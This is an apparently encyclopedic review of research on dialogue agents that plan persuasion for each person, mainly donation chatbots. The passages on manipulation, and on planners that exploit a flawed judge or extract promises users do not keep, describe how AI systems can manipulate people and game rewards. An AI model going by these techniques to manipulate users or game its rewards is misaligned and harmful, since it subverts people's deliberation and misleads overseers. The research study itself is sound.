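# Personalised Persuasion Planning in Language-Model Dialogue Agents

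## What it takes to plan persuasion for one person

Personalised persuasion planning is the attempt to build a dialogue agent that works out how to persuade each person individually. Such an agent would choose its arguments, its friendliness and what it reveals to suit the person, and would revise those choices as the conversation goes on. The work draws on how psychologists and marketers match messages to audiences and how computer scientists train dialogue systems to choose their next move. Large language models brought these older lines of research together because they can express almost any move fluently.

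Language models also persuade well without planning for the individual. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a British experiment with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations with 19 models moved people's political opinions by an average of about 10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Fitting the replies to people's attitudes and demographics added little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that some studies found a benefit of about 3 points from personalising, while others found a small effect or none. It is therefore still unclear how much personal planning adds to a good conversation that treats everyone alike.

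### A donation conversation

Suppose a children's hospital puts a fundraising agent on its website, and a visitor named Ruth opens the chat. The agent greets her and mentions a new ward. Ruth says she gave to a hospital appeal some years ago and never heard what happened to the money. The agent could now argue by citing the hospital's audited accounts, ask what she would have liked to hear, or befriend her with sympathy and small talk. It could also disclose something about itself, such as a reason for caring about the ward, but as software it would have to invent one. It decides to ask, and Ruth replies that she kept books for a living and likes to see where each pound goes. The agent then goes through the budget instead of telling the story it had ready about a young patient, and Ruth gives £5.

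The agent is the persuader and Ruth is the persuadee, the person whose belief or action the agent is trying to change. A persuasion strategy is a named type of move, such as a logical appeal, a personal story or a question about the user. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) identified ten strategies in conversations between human fundraisers and potential donors. They separated appeals, which are meant to change the listener's mind, from inquiries, which are questions that help make later appeals more personal. The strategy planner is the part of the agent that decided to ask Ruth a question, and the language model then put that decision into words. The user model is the agent's estimate of Ruth's traits, beliefs, interests and likely reactions, including that she is careful with money, has been disappointed once and is inclined to trust figures.

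If Ruth leaves feeling warmth, trust and connection, the agent has built rapport. Engagement is how much attention and time she gave the conversation, which researchers measure by replies, length, return visits or ratings. Neither guarantees a donation. Because real visitors are expensive to recruit, many developers train or test their agents on simulated users, which are language models told to play a person with given traits. They often have another language model, called a model judge, score the conversation in place of a human.

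An agent can tailor its approach to Ruth to different degrees. With a generic approach, it follows the same plan for every visitor. With a supplied profile, it has information about her before the chat begins, such as her age or her answers to a personality questionnaire. With in-conversation adaptation, it changes its approach because of what she says or does during the chat, as it did when it swapped the patient's story for the budget. The agent doesn't have to spend any of the conversation gathering a supplied profile, but the profile can become outdated. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, object to fixed profiles because a person's state of mind and intentions change during the conversation. Longer profiles may not help. Rand, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, told MIT News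 that political messages tailored to one attribute had been as persuasive as messages tailored to several.

In practice, even a generic approach adapts somewhat to the individual, because any competent language model will answer a question about the accounts. A fair test of personal planning therefore needs a control agent that converses equally well but lacks the profile or the planner. Comparing a planner with a leaflet would attribute the effect of conversation to planning. In the British experiment that Simon describes, conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a static message.

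Researchers use the word "disclosure" for four things. The first is self-disclosure, which is what the agent says about itself, true or invented. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the persuasion strategies. The second is the agent's admission that it is an AI. An agent can do either without the other. The third is user disclosure, which is what Ruth reveals and the information used to build the user model. The fourth is the agent's disclosure of facts about the hospital in some order. Chen and colleagues treat the order of topics as a separate planning problem, in which the agent starts from something that interests the persuadee and moves by small steps towards its goal.

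### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person can at least in theory resist. This excludes coercion, which works by threats or irresistible incentives. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

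An agent can use the same user model for rational persuasion or manipulation. Once it knows that an earlier charity disappointed Ruth, it can show her the new charity's accounts, or it can invent a donor who felt the same way and then changed their mind. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that generative AI carries new risks of manipulation partly because it can adjust to a user's replies in real time. They concede that their distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

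Researchers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. Bengio and colleagues describe it as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, which makes secrecy central. The definition that El-Sayed and colleagues adopt has no such condition, so under it an agent that openly plays on Ruth's guilt could still be manipulating her.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, even when it fails, because it subverts a person's ability to deliberate. It does outcome harm only if it changes the person's beliefs or behaviour in a way that damages their interests. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They counted the manipulative cues in the model's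 messages and separately measured how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the change. A donation or a shift in opinion is therefore little evidence of how the model persuaded someone, and the researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it may reflect honest argument as well as manipulation.

### Planning as a decision problem

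Planning involves more than choosing a good reply, because a move can help later in the dialogue. The agent's question to Ruth raised no money by itself, but it improved the argument that followed. Computer scientists describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which have four main parts. The state is the situation the agent faces when it chooses, which here is the dialogue so far. The action is the strategy it picks. The transition is the step to the next state, which depends on how the user replies. The reward is a number that scores the outcome.

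A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Planning means looking for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive turns and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Zeng and colleagues set up the task of persuading someone to donate to charity this way. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) did the same for wildfire evacuation, where a fire service operator must persuade reluctant residents to leave before the fire arrives.

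| Part | Ruth's conversation | Zeng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Everything said so far | The dialogue plus a personality estimate, updated each turn | The resident's recent replies |
| Action | Argue, ask, befriend or disclose | One of 27 strategies | One of several operator styles, such as empathetic or directive |
| Transition | Ruth's reply | The persuadee's reply | The resident's reply |
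| Reward | The size of her gift | Agreement and amount donated, less a penalty for a change of mind | 1 if the resident agrees to evacuate, otherwise 0 |

In a Markov decision process, the state must contain everything that affects what happens next, and the text of a conversation leaves some of this out. Two visitors can type the same sentence about an earlier appeal, one out of curiosity and the other out of lasting distrust, and the same next move will affect them differently. The user's traits therefore belong in the state, but the agent cannot see them. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a partially observable version of the model, in which the resident's beliefs, emotions and sense of danger form a hidden state and the operator observes only the resident's replies.

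The agent needs a user model to estimate what it doesn't know about the person. Zeng and colleagues use the latest exchange to predict 81 numbers describing the persuadee's personality, then add them to the agent's state. Their agent earned more reward with this estimate than without it, though a language model played the persuadee and other trained models supplied the reward. The persuader in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) infers the persuadee's intention, desire and belief from the dialogue before it picks a strategy. The benchmark Ψ-Bench addresses the separate question of how often such guesses are right.

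An agent's action can persuade a person, and it can also draw out information about them. A question may reveal a good deal about the person even if it does little to persuade them. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a trained persuader that asked diagnostic questions in roughly 80% of its first turns, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a commitment. The untrained model it started from offered far fewer concrete plans. Asking first does not by itself amount to planning for the individual, since an agent could ask everyone the same question and carry on identically whatever the answer. To demonstrate that an agent adapts during a conversation, an experimenter has to show that its later moves depend on what the person said.

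The transition is the hardest part to obtain. No formula predicts how Ruth will react, so developers learn from recorded conversations or use a simulated user in her place, and that substitution can change the result. When language models played the residents, the learned planner that Zhang and colleagues built succeeded 63% of the time on average, against 81% for a language model with no planner. When people played the residents, the planner succeeded more often, by 79% to 74%. That lead is small, at 44 successes in 54 conversations against 42 in 54 over the nine residents in the results. The participants were also acting a part, and their own homes were not at risk.

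The reward can also introduce errors. In the simulated evacuations, the model judge agreed with human annotators about success in only 72% of conversations. A planner trained on such a judge's ratings learns to produce conversations that the judge rates as successful, even where the judge is wrong.

### When tailoring pays

Write t(a, x) for the effect of strategy a on person x. For a whole conversation, a can stand for a complete plan. A generic agent uses whichever strategy has the highest average effect over everybody. A perfectly informed agent uses the best strategy for each person. The gain from personalising is the difference between the two averages:

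gain = E[maxₐ t(a, x)] − maxₐ E[t(a, x)]

The gain can never be negative, because a perfectly informed agent can always use the generic agent's strategy. The gain is zero whenever one strategy is best for everyone.

Suppose half the hospital's visitors are figure-minded, like Ruth, and half are story-minded. Strategy A cites the hospital's accounts, and strategy B tells a patient's story. The entries below show how many points each strategy moves each type of visitor on a scale of willingness to give.

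| | Figure-minded | Story-minded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Strategy B | 5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Best strategy for each | 6 | 5.5 | 5.75 |

The best generic strategy is A, which yields 5.5 points. Perfect tailoring yields 5.75, only 0.25 more, even though the best strategy differs between groups.

A real agent has to guess each visitor's type. If it guesses each type correctly with probability p and always acts on its guess, it averages 5 + 0.75p points, which beats the 5.5 from using A on everyone only when p is above two thirds. Random guessing averages 5.375, and guessing correctly 80% of the time averages 5.6. Compared with using A on everyone, recognising a story-minded visitor gains half a point, while mistaking a figure-minded visitor for a story-minded one loses one point, so correct guesses must be twice as common as wrong ones to break even.

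A more careful agent could avoid the loss by keeping to A unless it is more than two thirds sure that the visitor is story-minded. This works only if it can accurately estimate how reliable its guesses are. A question is not worth asking if the irritation it causes lowers the average result by more than a quarter of a point, even if the answer always reveals the visitor's type.

Differences between people in how well a strategy works, called heterogeneous effects, are necessary for tailoring to help, but not sufficient. If B moved story-minded visitors by 4.5 points instead of 5.5, the two groups would still respond differently, but A would be best for both and tailoring would gain nothing. The best option also has to change from one person to another, which Shchetkina and Berman (2024) call a crossover in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* They illustrate this with two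 hypothetical tests of a pair of sales messages, in which customers' spending varies with their income. In the first test, average spending is 24.5 with one message and 26.5 with the other, and choosing the message by income raises the average to 26.9. In the second, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5, and choosing by income adds nothing, although income changes the messages' effects by the same amount as in the first.

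Their general model assumes that people's responses to two messages follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The correlation between one person's responses to the two messages is ρ, and the better message leads by d on average. With θ = σ√(2(1 − ρ)), the gain is

θφ(d/θ) − d[1 − Φ(d/θ)]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The gain rises with σ and falls with ρ and d. If σ is 5 points, ρ is 0.9 and the messages do equally well on average, perfect tailoring adds about 0.9 points. Give one message a lead of 2 points and the gain drops to about 0.2.

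If people's responses to different approaches are highly correlated, some visitors warm to every approach and others resist them all. Knowing who is who then barely helps the agent choose an approach, even though people differ a great deal. Shchetkina and Berman also analysed two large field experiments with nudges to get a flu vaccination. Personalising improved on the best single nudge by 4% in the experiment with 22 versions and by 18% in the one with 19, where more relevant information about each person was available. They calculate that in both experiments a small reduction in the correlation would have raised the gain more than an equal proportional change in the other quantities. This suggests that a dialogue agent would benefit more from a few very different strategies than from many variants of one.

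### The psychological case for tailoring

Researchers usually expect crossovers in persuasion because of the elaboration likelihood model, which Wang and colleagues cite as their rationale for personalising. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed the model in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* to explain why nearly every factor psychologists had studied increased persuasion in some experiments, had no effect in others and reduced it in the rest. Their explanation depends on elaboration, which is how carefully a person thinks about the arguments. People who are motivated and able to think carefully take the central route, where they judge the arguments on their merits. Others take the peripheral route, where they rely on cues such as an attractive or expert speaker. Attitude change by the central route lasts longer, predicts behaviour better and is more resistant to counterarguments.

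Under this model, the hospital's budget suits Ruth because she cares where the money goes and can read accounts. A distracted visitor might respond more to a friendly manner, though the effect would probably fade sooner. Tailoring can also raise elaboration by making a message personally relevant, but that helps only if the arguments are good. Someone who thinks hard about a weak case will mostly have unfavourable thoughts, and the resulting dislike can also last. The model explains why the best strategy might differ between people, but not how large the differences are or whether an agent could detect them in a ten-minute chat.

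Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, report that most research has found matching messages to their recipients helpful, but they also describe cases in which it backfired. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, point out that most studies compare a matched message with a mismatched one, so an apparent benefit of matching may be harm done by the mismatch. Studies can separate the two effects by adding a neutral message that neither supports nor offends the reader's motives.

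In their experiment with 689 American adults, appeals to volunteer were less effective the more they clashed with a reader's own reasons for volunteering. In another experiment, with 1,101 participants, appealing to the wrong political values did more harm than appealing to the right ones did good. The two-type example has the same imbalance, which can make a neutral message for everyone more effective than an agent that guesses. However, both experiments used single written messages. An agent in conversation with Ruth could detect that it had misjudged her and change its approach, if she had not already closed the chat.

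## The Persuasion for Good donation dialogues

Experiments with single written messages leave out the recipient's replies, which a dialogue agent would have to adapt to. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,017 typed conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to the charity Save the Children. They also measured each participant's personality and values, and recorded who gave money. They wanted to learn which strategies work on which people, so that a future agent could choose a strategy to suit each person.

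### Collecting the conversations

The team recruited 1,285 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants first filled in four questionnaires, which yielded 23 scores:

- five for the "Big Five" personality traits, which are extroversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness
- six for moral concerns, such as care for others and respect for authority
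- ten for personal values, such as benevolence
- two for rational and intuitive styles of decision-making.

The team then assigned the roles of persuader and persuadee at random. Persuaders received tips on different strategies, with sample sentences. Persuadees knew only that they would talk about a charity. Each participant had to complete at least ten turns, and afterwards both privately entered how much of their task pay they would donate. Of the persuadees, 545 donated and 472 did not. The donations were real money, but the stakes were low, with an average donation of 35 cents.

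### Ten persuasion strategies

Four research assistants labelled 300 of the conversations using a scheme with seven appeals and three kinds of inquiry. They labelled each sentence separately because a single turn often contained several moves. They first practised on shared examples until Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance, was above 0.70 for every category.

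| Strategy | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Pointing to the charity's ratings or website | 779 |
| Donation information | Explaining that the gift comes out of the task payment | 362 |
| Logical appeal | Reasoning that a gift would make a tangible difference to children | 325 |
| Emotional appeal | Describing the dangers children face in Syria | 237 |
| Self-modelling | Promising to give too, or to match the gift | 150 |
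| Foot-in-the-door | Asking for a small sum first and a larger one later | 134 |
| Personal story | Telling how the persuader's family replaced birthday presents with donations | 91 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asking what the persuadee thinks of the charity | 180 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asking whether the persuadee has heard of the charity | 167 |
| Personal inquiry | Asking whether the persuadee has children or has given before | 151 |

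The other 1,737 sentences were greetings, thanks, direct requests for a donation and similar moves. The researchers didn't count direct requests as a strategy because every conversation, successful or not, had to include one.

Persuaders tended to use the strategies in a certain order. They usually asked whether the persuadee knew the charity within the first three turns, and credibility appeals were also more common early on. Logical and emotional appeals were frequent in the middle of the conversation, while donation information came later. Personal stories, self-modelling and foot-in-the-door requests appeared more evenly throughout. An agent could use this order as a plan without knowing anything about the person.

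### Recognising the strategies automatically

Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to label each of the persuader's sentences with one of the ten strategies or as "non-strategy". Its inputs were the sentence and its characters, the persuadee's previous message, the position in the conversation and a measure of sentiment. The network labelled 74.8% of sentences correctly, but its macro F1 was only 59.6% because it did worse on some of the less common labels. The F1 score for a label is high when the network finds most of the sentences that fit the label and rarely applies it to others. Macro F1 is the plain average over all the labels, so the 91 personal stories count as much as the 1,737 non-strategy sentences.

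The researchers compared this with 18.1% accuracy for always guessing the most common label, but 18.1% is the share of credibility appeals. By their counts, always guessing "non-strategy" would be right 40.3% of the time, so the network's advantage is smaller than the comparison suggests.

Personal stories were the main source of error, because the network mislabelled some of them as emotional appeals. It also confused logical appeals with emotional ones, and foot-in-the-door requests with logical appeals, since a persuader who asks for very little often argues that a little helps, as in "Even five cents can help save children's life." Many sentences fit two labels, but the network could assign only one. The same overlap affects a strategy planner that picks from this list, because an instruction to use one strategy may produce a sentence that also uses another.

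Giving the network the persuadee's previous message along with the persuader's sentence raised accuracy only from 74.3% to 74.4%, so it could identify a strategy almost as well without knowing what the persuader was replying to. This makes the labels useful for counting strategies, but they don't record whether a strategy was a good response to the person, which an agent needs to know to adapt during a conversation.

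### Which strategies went with giving

Removing repeat participants left 252 persuadees from the labelled conversations. To find out which strategies were associated with donations, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of donating any amount change with each factor. Donation information was the only strategy with a statistically significant effect across all persuadees (p < 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a result this strong less than 5% of the time). Its coefficient of 0.31 means the odds of a donation were about 1.36 times as high for each one-unit increase in its use. Personal stories had a slightly larger coefficient, 0.36, but it was not significant. If no strategy had any effect and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

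The finding also doesn't show that donation information caused people to give. Random role assignment prevented persuaders from choosing whom to approach, but they could still choose their strategies in response to what they heard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people who already intended to give may have been more likely to ask how, which would have prompted the donation information. In their sample conversation, the persuadee says the idea sounds great and asks whether the money comes out of the task payment, and the persuader's answer counts as donation information. In another conversation from the corpus, reprinted in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), the persuadee asks how to donate before the persuader has explained it. An experimenter could rule out the effect of prior intentions by assigning strategies at random.

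A larger analysis found that strategies predicted little about donations. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) had three language models label the persuaders' turns in all 1,017 conversations, using 41 strategies in 11 categories. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no category significantly associated with giving. They also built a statistical model to predict donations from the categories alone. Given one conversation that ended in a donation and one that didn't, it would rank the successful one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The analysis doesn't retest donation information, because its scheme treats practical arrangements as conversation management rather than persuasion.

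Petrova and colleagues found that guilt stood out among the individual strategies. Persuadees donated in 32.7% of the 104 conversations where the persuader tried to induce guilt, compared with 56.0% of the others. The causation may also be reversed here, with persuaders resorting to guilt after sensing a refusal. Consistent with this, 45.9% of persuadees donated when guilt first appeared early in the conversation, but only 15.6% did when it first appeared late.

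Personalising could still help even when average effects are weak, because a strategy that attracts half the persuadees and puts off the other half could have an average effect near zero. Researchers have to analyse the strategies together with the personality scores to look for such differences.

### Personality and strategy

Some traits predicted who would give. Across the full corpus, Wang and colleagues found that donations were more likely from older persuadees and from those with higher scores for agreeableness, care, benevolence or rational decision-making. Such results could help a charity decide whom to ask, but not how to ask them. For that, a trait has to change the effect of a strategy, which statisticians call an interaction. In its simplest form, the regression is

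log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂x + β₃sx

where p is the probability of giving, s is how much the persuader uses a strategy and x is the persuadee's score on a trait. The effect of the strategy on the log odds is β₁ + β₃x, so β₃ measures how much that effect changes with the trait.

Emotional appeals had no significant average effect, but they were linked to more giving among extroverts (β₃ = 0.54). Personal questions were linked to more giving among more neurotic people (0.76) and less giving among people who valued authority (−0.97). Wang and colleagues suggested that an agent could use more emotional appeals with extroverts.

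These were among the significant results from 130 published tests, one for each interaction between the ten strategies and 13 of the 23 psychological scores.

| Scores | Interactions | Expected by chance at p < 0.05 | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five personality traits | 50 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Six moral concerns | 60 | 3 | 4 |
| Two decision styles | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 130 | 6.5 | 11 |

Eleven significant interactions are more than expected by chance, but not by much. If the tests were independent and every true interaction were zero, 11 or more would still turn up about 6% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because the tests use the same people and related traits, so false positives tend to come in groups. None of the 11 reached p < 0.01, although chance alone would produce about one such result in 130 tests. A standard correction for multiple tests would require p below about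 0.0004. The researchers didn't publish the interactions for the ten personal values. If they tested those too, there were at least 230 tests, and chance would produce about 11.5 significant results.

The researchers expected strategies to work differently depending especially on the four psychological scores that predicted giving: agreeableness, care, benevolence and rational decision-making. Benevolence is one of the unpublished values, and the other three scores account for 30 of the interactions. Two of the 30 were significant, compared with the 1.5 expected by chance. Both were negative and involved agreeableness. Asking agreeable people whether they knew the charity was linked to less giving, and so was asking what they thought of it.

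In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues suggest asking people who score high on openness whether they know the charity. The interaction between openness and this question has the largest positive coefficient of the 130, at 1.40, but isn't statistically significant. Large coefficients are common when a small sample makes estimates imprecise, and interactions generally need much larger samples than average effects do.

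Even a confirmed interaction would help a planner only if the best strategy differed between extroverts and introverts.

Wang and colleagues took the interactions as support for heterogeneous effects, but warned against reading too much into them until the whole corpus was labelled. Petrova and colleagues labelled it but didn't test personality traits, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the interactions.

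### Promises and payments

Of the 236 persuadees who agreed to donate in the labelled conversations, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than promised and 7 gave more. The percentages Wang and colleagues report alongside these numbers don't match a total of 236, and fit a total of about 205 better. More agreeable people seemed more likely to donate what they promised, but the difference was not significant.

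The gap may exist because agreeing is a polite way to end a conversation, while participants entered the actual amount in private. It matters for planning because an agent rewarded when the user agrees could learn to elicit promises that users don't keep. Zeng and colleagues' penalty for a change of mind partly addresses this.

The donation amounts are also less reliable than they look. Petrova and colleagues report a mean donation of $2.17, about six times the original figure. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) reports a mean of $39.74 and a median of $0.25 for 300 of the conversations. Nobody could give more than their task payment, so a few impossibly large entries may have inflated that mean. Whether someone donated is probably a safer measure than how much they gave, but the number of donors is also in dispute. The same paper reports 220 donors in its 300 conversations.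 If those are the labelled conversations, at most 212 people can have donated, because 88 promised to donate but gave nothing.

### From corpus to test bed

Wang and colleagues named a "user-adaptive" system as their next step, an agent that chooses its strategies using information from a user's profile. They also wanted the agent to identify itself as a machine and to obtain active consent to use personal data.

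The corpus soon became a standard test bed for persuasive agents, partly because real people wrote both sides of each conversation. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) used its labels to build a chatbot, and *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (2023) used its strategies to test a planner. According to *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind* (2025), human-written collections are realistic but small and narrow. Language models can generate far more conversations on far more topics, but when one model writes both sides, information that only one side should have can leak to the other.

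In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the amount donated using only the persuader's turns in the corpus. Their method had a typical error of 4.63, compared with 102 and 152 for two simpler methods. If these figures are in dollars, the error is still about 13 times the average donation in the original paper.

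Work on personalisation has also relied on predictions. *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome* (2024) used the corpus's personality scores and donation records to estimate persuadees' traits and look for better replies. *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion* (2025) compared alternative replies by the donations its own models predicted. No real persuadee received those replies, so the predicted gains depend on how accurately the models predict people's reactions.

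The corpus is also too small for some training methods. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2024) kept the first two to eight turns of each training conversation and used ChatGPT to write the rest, producing seven new versions of each. The new endings reflect ChatGPT's predictions of how donors behave, and they involved no real donations.

Recent tests often replace the human persuadee with a language model. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play potential donors with assigned personas, while a smaller model judged their willingness to give. An agent with no list of strategies succeeded in 55.3% of conversations, compared with 76.0% for one given the original ten strategies and 83.3% for one given an expanded list of 31, each with a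 description. The best agent won over half of the simulated users who started out as firm non-donors.

These gains are much larger than the weak link between strategies and donations in the human conversations would suggest. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Nozue and colleagues changed the agent's instructions, while Petrova and colleagues looked for correlations in existing conversations. Human annotators in the newer study found the agent with the expanded list more persuasive than the one with ten strategies in 72.5% of comparisons, but they were reading transcripts and weren't being asked for money. The study counted a simulated donor as persuaded if it stated a clear intention to donate, whereas 88 people in the human conversations agreed to donate and then gave nothing.

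## Donation chatbots that ask personal questions and talk about themselves

*Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) came a year after the Persuasion for Good corpus and shared several of its researchers. It put a chatbot in the persuader's role and had it ask people for real money, to test whether personal questions raise donations and whether it matters if people know they are talking to a machine.

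### The Jessie experiment

The researchers recruited 790 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid each of them $2 and invited them to give any part of it to Save the Children. Everyone chatted with the same bot, Jessie, but the researchers randomly varied its displayed name and its opening questions. About half the participants saw "Jessie" in front of every message, and the rest saw "Jessie (bot)". Jessie opened with two personal questions, two non-personal questions, all four or none. These combinations produced eight groups of about 100 people.

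The personal questions were whether the user had children and whether they knew about the dangers children face in conflict zones. The non-personal questions were whether they had heard of Save the Children and whether they had given to a charity before. This division is debatable because a question about past giving is labelled personal in the original corpus.

After the questions, Jessie followed a fixed agenda. It made a credibility appeal, then emotional and logical appeals. Next it said it would donate too, asked for a small sum and told a personal story. If the user agreed to give, Jessie asked how much and then asked for more. A classifier sorted each user message into one of 14 types so Jessie could break off to answer questions about the charity. To word its appeals, the software searched the corpus for messages human fundraisers had written in similar contexts.

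The agenda did not depend on what users said about themselves. Jessie made the same appeals in the same order to parents and to people without children, apart from differences in wording. The experiment therefore tested the effect of asking personal questions, but not what an agent could gain by using the answers.

Overall, 45% of participants donated, compared with 54% of the persuadees in the human conversations. The choice of opening questions made no significant difference, and the groups that heard no questions donated slightly more. With about 200 people per type of opening, comparisons between openings have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

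### Who thought Jessie was human

The label hardly changed what people believed. In a survey after the chat, 36.1% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought their partner was human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw "Jessie". When Shi and colleagues compared people by belief instead of by label, the odds of donating were about 1.55 times as high among those who thought Jessie was human (β = 0.44).

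Belief also interacted with the type of question (β = 1.02). The odds ratio for personal questions versus no questions was about 2.8 times as high among people who thought Jessie was human as among those who thought it was a bot. The researchers concluded that personal questions work when people believe a human is asking, and that perceived identity matters more than displayed identity.

However, they had randomised the label and not the belief. Jessie kept making appeals until the user agreed or the appeals ran out, so people who refused saw more repetition. One participant decided that Jessie was a bot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". Refusing to donate may therefore have led people to think Jessie was a bot, as well as the other way round. The personal questions may also have influenced the belief. Another participant thought Jessie was human because it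 had asked about being a parent and seemed warm. Grouping people by a belief that the questions may have changed loses the protection of random assignment.

A further analysis included only people who believed the label they saw. Among them, the bot label reduced the odds of donating by about 40%. But the analysis compares the third of the "Jessie" group who thought it was human with the nearly two thirds of the "Jessie (bot)" group who thought it was a bot. This is largely the same comparison of beliefs, so it has the same problem.

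In this smaller group, donations correlated weakly with how competent (0.20) and how warm (0.17) people found Jessie, and hardly at all with how engaged they felt (0.03). People who thought Jessie was human were also more likely to donate a different amount than they had stated in the chat. Shi and colleagues suggest that people promise more to a human to save face.

### Adding answers and acknowledgement to an agenda

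Jessie's successor did more to respond to what users said. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* introduced a system called RAP, short for Response-Agenda Pushing. It builds each message in up to four steps:

1. A classifier decides whether the user has asked a factual question, made a comment or done neither.
2. For a factual question, the system finds the most similar question in the corpus and retrieves its answer. For a comment, a general-purpose chatbot called BlenderBot 2.0 writes a social reply, which the system drops if the chatbot flags it as potentially unsafe.
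3. A language model called BART reads the conversation, including the new reply, and writes the next item on the persuasive agenda.
4. The system joins the reply and the agenda item into one message.

For example, one user said that many developing countries lack systems to protect children. RAP agreed, added a sentence about war zones and then made an emotional appeal about growing up amid violence. BART on its own replied to the same remark by saying that it would donate some of its money.

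Making BART carry out the planned strategy took extra training. The researchers gave it a code *c* for the strategy and trained it to predict each word xᵢ of a message from that code and the words before it:

P(x | c) = ∏ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

This alone produced the intended strategy less than 30% of the time. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the ordinary training loss L꜀:

L = L꜀ + α[f(y) ≠ c]

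Here y is the message BART generates and f(y) is the strategy a classifier assigns to it. The bracket equals 1 if f(y) differs from the planned strategy and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty, BART matched the plan 62% of the time. The classifier makes many mistakes, so it probably marked some correct messages as wrong.

RAP adapted its acknowledgements to each user but went through its strategies in the same order with everyone. The researchers left training a strategy planner for future work.

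In the evaluation of RAP, 108 students from a university course on language processing each talked to a chatbot and then rated it from 1 to 5. Of these, 57 were randomly assigned to RAP and 51 to BART alone. The students said whether they intended to donate, but gave no money.

| | BART alone | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 2.53 | 3.00 |
| Confident | 3.35 | 3.72 |
| Friendly | 3.16 | 3.39 |
| Persuasive | 2.63 | 2.72 |
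| Increased my intention to donate | 3.00 | 3.19 |
| Words per user message | 3.70 | 5.75 |

RAP scored better on all 11 ratings, but only the differences in competence and confidence were significant at the 5% level. The difference in persuasiveness was 0.09 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4. The longer replies suggest that acknowledgement increased engagement, but the study provides little evidence that it increased persuasion.

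RAP's friendliness rating was highest, at 3.58, in conversations where it had answered a factual question, but the students who asked questions may have been more interested from the start. RAP handled unfamiliar subjects badly. When a student brought up the war in Ukraine, BlenderBot produced no safe reply, and BART wrote about conflicts in other countries instead.

A single modern language model can do the work of all RAP's components. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with people more often than human persuaders did and offered more pleasantries. Participants found its conversations more pleasant. It also wrote eight sentences for every two from a human and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. The humans were better at asking questions about the participant. Since the model already acknowledges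 what people say, a planner would add more by deciding what to ask and how to use the answer.

### Changing the agent's tone

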